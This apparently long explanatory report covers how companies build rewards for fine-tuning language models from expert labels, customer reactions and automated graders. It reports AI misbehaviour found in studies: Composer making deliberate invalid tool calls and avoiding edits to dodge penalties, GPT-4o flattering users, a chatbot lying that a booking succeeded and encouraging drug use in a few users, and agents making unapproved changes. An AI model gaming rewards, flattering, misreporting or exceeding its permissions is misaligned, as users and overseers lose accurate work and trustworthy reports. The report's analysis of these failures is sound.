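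Bridgewater then bought labels from vendors that used non-experts, but models trained on these labels did poorly too. The researchers read the reasoning a model wrote before its answers and realised that the labels were often wrong. To save their investors' time, they trained a model on the vendors' labels and had it label the same documents again. Whenever its answer differed from the vendor's label, an investor decided the correct label. The researchers reasoned that if a model couldn't reproduce a label from its own training data, either the document was difficult or the label was wrong.

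The final model, a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B trained on Tinker, reached 84.7% accuracy on documents kept out of training, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model tested. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than that model and cost roughly a fourteenth as much to run.

Bridgewater credits "proprietary investor-taste labels" in its own version of the report, but the published experiments vary only the training method, so it is unknown how much the investors' corrections contributed. Ordinary GRPO reached 73.5%, below the best frontier model. Three changes to the method, including how it mixed the six tasks, brought the model to 84.7%, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 10 to 12.5 points. If the 73.5% run already used the corrected labels, as the order of the account suggests, then better labels alone were not enough to beat a well-prompted frontier model.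 To measure the effect of the corrections, Bridgewater would have had to run its final method on the vendors' original labels as well. The report also omits how many labels the investors reviewed and how many they changed.

The companies also evaluated their own work. As The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, both have an interest in the result, and Thinking Machines Lab sells the training service. The result is still useful to a company that wants to copy its own experts' decisions, since their labels are the right standard for that. It is weaker evidence that the model is better at finance than its rivals, which had not been given examples of Bridgewater investors' decisions.

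### Errors that the model learns to repeat

Some invented numbers show what this kind of review can achieve. Suppose a vendor delivers 1,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 200 are wrong. A model trained on them disputes 140 of the wrong labels and 40 of the correct ones:

| Invented example | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disputes the label, expert reviews it | 140 | 40 | 180 |
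| Model agrees with the label, nobody reviews it | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the experts are always right, they correct 140 labels and the error rate falls from 20% to 6%. At five minutes a document, reviewing the 180 documents takes 15 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. If they had picked 180 documents at random, they would have found only about 36 errors and left an error rate of 16.4%. If the experts are right nine times out of ten, they miss 14 of the 140 errors and wrongly change 4 of the 40 correct labels, so the error rate falls to 7.8%.

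The experts should not see the model's answer before they decide. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 people in which raters who saw a language model's suggested labels tended to adopt them. The suggestions made the raters more confident but no faster. It also helps to include some documents whose labels are undisputed, because an expert who knows that every label is suspect may start to look for reasons to change them.

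The 60 errors that match the model's predictions are harder to deal with, because reviewing the disputed documents, however carefully, won't find them. Some go undetected because they follow a pattern. For example, if the vendor's workers wrongly mark every story about Trump's territorial claims as relevant, the model learns to do the same. Others go undetected because a large model can memorise its training data, including labels that follow no pattern.

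Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how quickly memorisation hides errors. They trained image classifiers on photographs that people had labelled. In one dataset, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%. A company that compared predictions with labels at that point would conclude that its labels were nearly perfect. The Bridgewater report doesn't include how long the first model was trained, so outsiders can't judge how many errors it had already memorised.

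The comparison should therefore happen early in training, or use answers the model gave throughout training. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) got the best results in most of its tests by averaging the model's predictions over all its passes through the data. A company can also split the data into parts and check each part with a model trained only on the others, which can't have memorised the labels it is checking. This requires several training runs and did not consistently detect more errors in the paper's tests. Those tests used images and tables, so the best method for long documents may differ.

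Li and colleagues propose a way to find wrong labels even after the model has memorised them. For each example, they calculate which of the model's weights the label would change, ignoring the size of the change, and compare that pattern with what is typical for each category. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern that fits neither category, but changing the label back to "cat" makes the pattern fit the other cats. The method found 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In a set with 100 categories, it caught 54% of wrong labels from an unrelated group but only 28% of those from a closely related category. A company would probably see the same weakness, since its vendor's workers are more likely to confuse two similar kinds of report than to mistake an email for a central bank statement. The method also needs calculations inside the model that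 hosted training services don't normally offer.

Whichever method a company uses, it needs to check a random sample of the undisputed labels. In the invented example, experts who review 100 of the 820 will find about seven errors. The true number among the 820 could be roughly 30 to 110, which is imprecise but much better than assuming zero. If they find none, there could still be about 25. The company should also read the errors one by one to see whether several share a feature. If they do, it can have experts review every document with that feature, whether or not the model disputed its label.

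A second finance project, Spörer's *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), used a similar review for its test of 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports. Before the main test, Spörer had several models answer the questions and reviewed every answer that a model grader marked wrong. He found 82 faulty entries in the answer key, of which 67 were incomplete and 15 contained claims that the report did not support. The models had not trained on the key, so they could not have memorised its errors, but they could still make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Spörer found that models and people both confuse the figures for one division with those for the whole company. When the model and the key share such a mistake, the grader marks the answer correct and the review misses it.

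Spörer's project also shows that such labelling is hard even under good conditions. His annotators worked full-time for several weeks, without time pressure and with instructions to double-check everything, but the human accuracy he uses as a benchmark is only 82.8%.

### Who does the labelling

According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to produce training data, and pitch themselves as something like Uber for this work. Their main customers are AI labs. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The market researcher Sacra estimates in its profile *Mercor* that the company's annualised revenue grew from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026.

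Hourly pay varies widely. In January, Mercor advertised jobs paying from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and claimed an average of $86, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor's *Business Domain Expert*, a listing for people to evaluate AI on administration, marketing, personnel and accounting tasks, offers $60 to $80. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October a civil rights attorney could earn $400. At $150 an hour, the 15 hours of review in the invented example would cost $2,250, and reviewing all 1,000 labels would cost $12,500.

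Mercor screens applicants with an AI interviewer that asks about their field, and its staff then review the interview. Successful applicants go through a background check and install software that monitors their computers, according to a 2026 feature in *The Verge* and *New York Magazine* by Josh Dzieza, who spoke to more than 30 data workers. An interview can show that someone knows accounting, but the buyer also needs to know whether they apply its rubric as its own accountants would.

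Some vendors may not have made even basic checks on their experts. In 2025 the business magazine *Inc* obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that trained Google's systems in 2023 and 2024. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager told *Inc* that nobody verified the degrees that clients required. Scale AI disputed the story and said that it removed spam before anything reached customers. Its current sales page, *The human experts behind frontier AI*, advertises "verified experts", including investment bankers and portfolio managers, but gives no error rates, so buyers have to measure those themselves.

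Even qualified people may do poor work if the terms of the job get worse. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed reported that, as projects went on, requirements grew while pay and the time allowed shrank. In one case the target fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. Thousands of people tagging videos for Meta at $21 an hour lost that project and were invited to do the same work for $16. Mercor replied that project work can change or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. These are workers' accounts, and nobody measured whether their labels got worse, but people would probably check a document less carefully in less than half the time.

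The customer can cause this pressure without noticing. People in the industry told Dzieza that AI labs often change their instructions after seeing the first batch. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the original price no longer covers the work, so the vendor cuts pay or demands more speed. A company that revises its rubric halfway through, as it often should, can avoid this by asking the vendor how long the revised task takes and paying for the extra time.

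Dzieza's interviews also suggest that vendors' time records are unreliable. Some workers switched off the tracking software while they read the instructions, or finished tasks unpaid, because they feared losing the job if they exceeded the target time. Their recorded times are therefore too short, and the buyer may take them as proof that the target is realistic or suspect careful workers of rushing.

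### When raters ask a chatbot

Data vendors forbid workers to use AI because they sell human judgement, but some workers use it anyway. The woman whose target fell to three and a half hours had to write requests that a language model would fail. She turned off the tracker, asked two chatbots for ideas, and had another make the result sound more human.

Researchers who hire workers online see the same thing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 of them. Of the 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had noticed some that seemed to come from a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so the others may have missed cases. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

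When raters use AI without disclosing it, the company doesn't get the expert judgment it paid for. On Bridgewater's tasks, chatbots with a simple prompt were right about half the time, so a rater who copied their answers would have been right about as often. These errors are also hard to find afterwards, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will often make the same mistake. The model being trained may make it too, in which case its answer will match the wrong label.

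Detecting raters' use of chatbots mostly depends on their writing. The researchers in the survey looked for a typical AI style, overly fluent or generic answers, similar answers from different people, leftover formatting marks and unusually fast work. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider as unreliable as a person's own impression. A rater who only clicks "relevant" or "irrelevant" leaves no writing to examine. The company can ask for a one-sentence reason with each label, but a chatbot can write that too.

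Making AI harder for raters to use may help more. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people judge posts about well-being, prohibited AI in its instructions, blocked AI agents that run in a web browser, and flagged anyone who copied the text of a post. A rater can still photograph the screen with a phone, and the study acknowledges that no protocol can rule out AI use completely.

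### Comparing the quality controls

The same researchers put three attention checks, each telling the rater which label to choose, into every batch of 30 posts and discarded the batch if the rater failed two. These checks catch raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and misunderstand the subject, or those who paste everything into a chatbot, since a chatbot can follow the instruction too.

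**Seeded test items** are more demanding. The company's experts agree on the answers to some real documents, and the vendor mixes these, unmarked, into the raters' work. Each rater needs a fair number of them. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of scoring at least 90% on 20 items, but less than a 1% chance on 100. The best test items are documents that experts find clear and chatbots get wrong, like some of Bridgewater's news articles, because they also expose raters who rely on a chatbot. The company should replace the items regularly, since raters on one project often share a chat channel and may discuss them.

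Seeded items measure the rater, and leave the errors in the other labels where they are. **Double labelling** finds individual errors by giving each document to two raters and sending disagreements to an expert. How well it works depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. In another invented example, both raters are wrong on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels:

| Raters' mistakes | Raw agreement | Disagreements for the expert | Errors left if the expert is always right |
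|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 320 | 40 |
| Mostly shared (both wrong on the same 150) | 90% | 100 | 150 |

The raters with shared mistakes look better by the usual measures because they agree more often, have a higher kappa and leave the expert less to do, yet nearly four times as many errors remain. If a vendor reports a sudden rise in agreement, its raters may have improved, or they may all have started using the same chatbot. The buyer can find out which only by having experts label a random sample.

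If the labellers make mistakes independently, double labelling leaves 40 errors, compared with 60 for the model-assisted review in the earlier example. It also needs 1,000 extra labels from the vendor and 320 expert decisions instead of 180. Using a model to find disputed labels is cheaper where expert time is the main cost. Double labelling makes more sense if the company has no trained model yet or suspects that its model has memorised the labels.

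A vendor can also tie its raters' pay to expert review. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project to describe videos in detail, annotators earned base pay plus a bonus for correct work, which they lost if a reviewer had to fix their mistakes. Reviewers earned a bonus for each correction and paid a penalty if the correction was wrong. Without the penalty, they would have had a reason to change answers that were already right. A third group audited the reviewers at random and handled appeals. The scheme rewards accuracy over speed, but it only works if the auditors know the right answer.

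A buyer can also supervise the vendor directly. *SAM 3* (2025), the paper on Meta's model for outlining objects in images, describes how the researchers checked both the annotators and the vendor's quality team. They met the vendor every week, used a shared spreadsheet to answer questions about odd cases, and added the answers to the guidelines. The vendor could then give each annotator specific feedback, and repeat errors fell. By contrast, workers on Surge AI's platform told Dzieza that the company often dismissed them without explanation, so neither they nor their replacements learned from any mistakes.

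Good supervision takes time to work. In the video project, new annotators typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, and this training was the pipeline's largest expense. For a small answer key, a vendor may not be worth the trouble, because an expert who spends five minutes on each prompt can label 200 in about 17 hours.

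## Using customer reactions and business results as the reward

A company whose product is already in use can collect feedback cheaply from the people who use it, without hiring raters. Customers rate answers, accept or delete suggestions, ask again when an answer doesn't help, and buy things or leave. But they seldom do these things to tell the company whether an answer was correct, so each kind of reaction measures something slightly different from quality.

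| Signal | What it measures | Delay and frequency | Whose reaction is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, hearts | Whether the user felt strongly enough to click | Seconds to minutes; rare | Most users, including those who left without a word |
| Accepted or rejected suggestions | Whether the suggestion looked right at the time | Seconds; nearly every suggestion gets one | Colleagues who find the mistake later |
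| Repeat questions and complaints | Whether the answer missed something, or the request was unclear | The next message; common in long conversations | Users who gave up, or who believed a wrong answer |
| Escalations to staff | Whether the customer still wanted a person | Minutes to days; depends on how easy staff are to reach | Customers who couldn't find a way to reach anyone |
| Clicks | Whether the text attracted attention | Seconds; a few per hundred views for Facebook ads | People whom the text annoyed, who look the same as people who never noticed it |
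| Sales | Whether the customer paid | Hours to months; rare | Customers who regret the purchase |

Ratings are so rare that only a large product collects enough of them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a support bot that sends 10,000 messages a day would get about ten hearts.

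Complaints are more common but harder to find. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 chatbot conversations by hand. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out the feedback, it found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it picked contained no feedback.

Companies usually turn customer reactions into a reward by training a reward model on them. A company with a lot of traffic can instead release each new version to customers and train on what they do, so customers see the answers produced in training.

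### Clicks on Facebook ads

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how clicks were used to train the model behind it. Advertisers had often tested several texts for one ad while keeping the image and the target audience the same, so the researchers could attribute any difference in clicks to the text. They built about 7 million pairs from these tests, using only texts with at least 2,000 views, and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama 2 model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

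The reward model picked the right text in only 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably partly because click rates are noisy. If 3.3% of viewers click on one text and 3.1% on another in the long run, the better text will be ahead only about 64% of the time after 2,000 views each. For it to be ahead 95% of the time, each text needs about 42,000 views.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that purchases are closer to what advertisers want, but considered them too rare to train on. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, the same comparison would take more than 2 million views of each text. Few companies have that many customers.

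Meta tested the trained model for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. Half got this model, and the rest got one that had only learned to imitate sample ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with the trained model and 3.1% with the other, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their ads with the trained model, which suggests that they liked its texts. The test did not measure purchases or whether the texts were true, but advertisers had to select a text before it ran, so someone who knew the product could reject a false claim.

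The reward model also had faults that training could exploit. After enough training steps, its scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers used a small round of human labelling and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the ad-writing model. They also subtracted points for length because the ad-writing model tended to write too much.

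### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

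$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A company that wants fewer interruptions can raise the penalty for rejections.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was that they had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

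Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs standard tests to catch any decline, and releases the next version. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

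Training also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad rewards. One was to deliberately make an invalid call to a tool, such as the one it uses to read files, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples earned neither a reward nor a penalty. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely and the share of invalid calls grows. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

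Composer also asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Both problems came from the same reward arithmetic that works well for Tab. It works there because doing nothing is often the right choice when the user hasn't requested a suggestion, but a Composer user has asked for something.

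Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. This is true only if their objections affect the reward. Programmers could presumably see that Composer had failed to edit their code, but the reward didn't account for this until Cursor's staff intervened.

### Ratings that favoured flattery

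In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not describe a training run without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

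OpenAI's checks before the release also failed to catch the flattery. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the users' positive response. OpenAI's trials with users rely partly on the same thumbs ratings that it had added to the reward. If users rate flattering answers highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial, so the trial can't reveal the problem.

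OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery, giving more weight to testers' impressions, and allowing problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when users' ratings are good. It still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong, in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

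Han and colleagues at Meta measured the trade-off more directly. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Messages that got a heart | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
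| 0.3 | 0.128% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

With the largest weight, hearts rose by 28%, or only 28 more per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as other messages to have received one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that hearts were probably useful only for improving tone, and that the version with the smaller weight struck a better balance.

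*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people like flattery. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They may change their minds later, which an immediate thumbs-up won't reflect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which a chatbot risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, but ratings were well below average where the chatbot had actually distorted a user's actions or value judgements.

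### Who responds

The users who give ratings also differ from those who don't. Meta's hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward based on them will mostly reflect what works in those conversations. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read some of these and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

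More data won't correct this bias, because the model's style affects who responds. In this invented example, 10,000 people use each of two versions of a support bot:

| | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who got the help they needed | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs up | 80 (1% of them) | 210 (3% of them) |
| Customers who did not | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs down | 80 (4% of them) | 60 (2% of them) |
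| Positive share of ratings | 50% | 78% |

The warm version helps 1,000 fewer people but gets much better ratings, because satisfied customers are keener to thank it and dissatisfied ones are reluctant to criticise it. Having ten times as many users wouldn't change the percentages. To detect the problem, the company needs to look at customers who gave no rating. It can have experts grade a random sample of all conversations, or contact a random sample of customers a few days later and ask whether they got what they needed. Some of those customers won't reply, but the company can at least check whether reply rates differ between the two versions.

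### Answers that customers cannot check

Even if every customer gave a rating, many couldn't tell whether an answer was right. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users who asked a chatbot to book a trip. The booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see that. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

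In another of their tests, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed almost no change. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent real ones, but the test shows how an average over all users could hide serious harm to a few.

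El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it less honest. They had two small open-weight models write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign messages for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The models wrote alternative versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the winning versions, which is simpler than RFT because losing versions play no part. In a variant of the method, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, and afterwards GPT-4o checked new messages for false or misleading claims. The variant produced these results:

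| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The increases were mostly small in absolute terms, and some may be due to chance. The rate in Llama's sales pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points, less than the 0.7-point spread among GPT-4o's three checks of the untrained model (1.8% to 2.5%). The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where false claims nearly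 tripled. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

The paper's summary makes the sales result look stronger than it is by pairing a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deception, though the two figures come from different training methods. Results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of by biography, misleading sales claims still rose by 18% on average, but false election claims did not rise.

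The experiments show that a sales reward may fail to penalise false claims, but they don't show that competition always makes a model dishonest. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, real people chose the trained model's description 56.2% of the time. They had only the descriptions to judge by. Real buyers would receive the product and could return it, so a reward based on sales minus returns would penalise some of the false claims that a reward based on sales alone encourages.

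### When a business result beats an opinion

The argument for using business results is that they measure what worked, which raters can only predict. Jiang and colleagues point out that thousands of people rate each ad by clicking or not clicking, so the click rate is less noisy than the opinion of a few labellers. Han and colleagues add that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share its users' priorities. If the aim is to write an ad that people click on, an expert's dislike of an ad that gets many clicks doesn't count against it.

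This argument is weaker when the model can improve the result without doing the job better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies could train customer support models on resolution rates, satisfaction scores or response times, but did not test this. Suppose a support bot handles 1,000 conversations. It passes 200 to staff, and another 100 customers come back within a week with the same problem. After training to reduce escalations, it passes on only 120 out of 1,000, but 250 customers come back. Escalations have fallen by 40%, but the bot now fails to solve 370 problems instead of 300. The company should count repeat contacts as failures and check that customers can still reach a person easily.

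A company also has to know whether the answer caused the result. Customers with billing disputes probably ask for a human agent more often than customers with forgotten passwords, whatever the bot tells them. A reward model trained on ordinary logs may learn to recognise billing disputes and little else. It would then give all answers about billing similarly low scores, which wouldn't help the bot learn which ones are better. Meta avoided this problem by comparing texts for the same ad. A support department could do something similar by randomly giving customers with the same type of problem one of two answers.

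Results that take months to arrive, such as contract renewals, are hard to trace to a single answer. By then the company may also have changed its prices or replaced the model. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

### Choosing how to use the signal

Customer reactions can serve as the main reward if nearly every answer gets a prompt reaction, the customer can judge the answer, and a bad answer mostly harms the person who reacts. Cursor's Tab nearly meets these conditions, although an accepted suggestion may still contain a bug that someone else has to fix. The company should track how often the model declines, asks a question or produces an error, because the model can easily avoid a bad reaction by doing any of these.

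If the reaction measures only part of quality, as hearts do, it should have a small weight alongside a reward for correctness. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule: count hearts only when the answer is already helpful enough. Suppose the reward is 0.7 times helpfulness plus 0.3 times the predicted chance of a heart. A needless goodbye with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a 0.9 chance of a heart gets 0.41, while a useful but dry answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a 0.1 chance of a heart gets 0.38. If answers with a helpfulness below 0.4 get zero, the dry answer gets the higher reward.

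Slow or rare results, such as sales after returns, work better as a secondary check than as the reward. The company randomly assigns customers to the old or new model and cancels the release if results get worse. Detecting small changes in rare events requires large trials. Even with a million prompts for each version, Meta's 9.7% rise in hearts had a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The check should also use a different signal from the reward, or it will miss the same kind of problem that OpenAI's trial missed.

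Where customers can't judge the answers, as with much legal or medical advice, their reactions are best used as a source of prompts. A complaint or a repeat question shows where the model may be failing, and an expert can then write the correct answer or a new criterion for the rubric. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much complaints help. The researchers planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions and asked models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated complaint. A small model fixed 43% of the errors without a complaint and 78% with one, and a larger model fixed 86% and 96%. Real complaints are less reliable. The researchers' filter classified only 48% of complaints in real conversations as reasons to change the answer for everyone. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and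 then says that it should be vegan has added a requirement, not found a mistake.

Liu and colleagues found that training on answers rewritten in response to complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think such studies underestimate the value of complaints because model graders judge the results. They took planted errors that the larger model had fixed only when given a complaint, and showed a model grader both the corrected answer and the one that was still wrong. The grader preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time. A company that relies on a model grader to decide which complaints were worth acting on may discard many useful ones, so an expert should check a sample of the rejected corrections.

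## Writing the criteria for an automated grader

A company can put its experts' standard into a form that a grader can apply in several ways. If a program can test the result, as with a database query, that is usually the best choice. If it can't, but each question has a known answer, the grader can compare the model's answer with an answer key. If there is no single right answer, experts can write a rubric. Experts who can't explain what makes an answer good may still be able to say which of two is better. Each kind of grader makes typical mistakes:

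| Grader | Good answer it may reject | Bad answer it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a key | The right answer in other words | A lucky guess |
| Similarity to a key | The right answer in other words | A wrong answer that shares words with the key |
| Running the code | A correct query that returns its columns in another order | A query that is right only for the test data |
| Final state of a database | The right change with a differently worded note | The right change with a false message to the customer |
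| Rubric | A good answer that the rubric's writers didn't foresee | An answer that meets every criterion and misses the point |
| Choice between two answers | A good answer next to a better one | The best of several bad answers |

### Checking the result with a program

Scale AI trained models to write database queries for a global insurance company (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*). Experts wrote 506 questions about the company's financial data and a correct query for each. The grader ran the model's query and compared its result with the correct result, so a query could differ from the expert's and still be marked correct.

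A wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. For example, a query that doesn't exclude cancelled policies will pass if the test data contain none, so the data need to include such cases. Many queries also use today's date, which gives meaningless results on historical data, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed date. They also checked that the model was given enough information to write the expert's query.

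In the summary of results, the trained model answered 46.9% of questions correctly, compared with 21.9% for a much larger untrained one. In the detailed account, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 40.6%. All four figures are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had 32 questions or a small multiple of 32. With 32 questions, the 95% confidence interval for 46.9% would run from about 31% to 64%. Training probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

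Many business agents change records instead of returning an answer. Suppose a customer asks a hotel's support agent for a quiet room. The agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. A grader that reads only the reply might pass the agent. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses this example to introduce ThinkingBox, a system that inspects the records the agent leaves behind.

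ThinkingBox loads a fresh copy of a small, invented company database before every attempt. Another language model plays the customer and reveals details, such as the booking reference, only when the agent asks. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state that correct work would have produced. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the reward as a product of checks:

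$$R = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m$$

Each check $c$ is 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the reward zero. For example, an agent that adds the quiet-room request but also alters another guest's booking gets zero reward. The checks mostly don't depend on the order of the agent's actions, because an agent that reads the support ticket first, or repeats a failed search, may still do the job correctly.

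Database checks don't cover what the agent tells the customer or whether it guessed. Only 30 of ThinkingBox's 507 test tasks also check the agent's final message, for instance by asking a model grader whether the agent warned the customer that the room isn't guaranteed. In the other 477, an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false and still pass. Microsoft's *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly guesses an item is in stock. A company that wants the agent to look it up also has to check the record of the agent's actions.

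In October 2026 Microsoft published details of a training run that used these checks as the reward. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, the researchers chose 187 training tasks that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They trained it for 50 steps with GRPO, then gave it the 507 test tasks, 20 times each:

| Result on the 507 test tasks | Before training | After training |
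|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The gain in average success is too large to be chance, since Li and colleagues report standard errors of only about 1.6 points. Training made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally, which is valuable to a company whose customers get one attempt each, but it did not widen the range of tasks the model could solve.

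Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (2026) describes a traveller who wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and after training it never did. An agent that refused every request would also leave that booking untouched, so the training tasks must include some where the agent should act.

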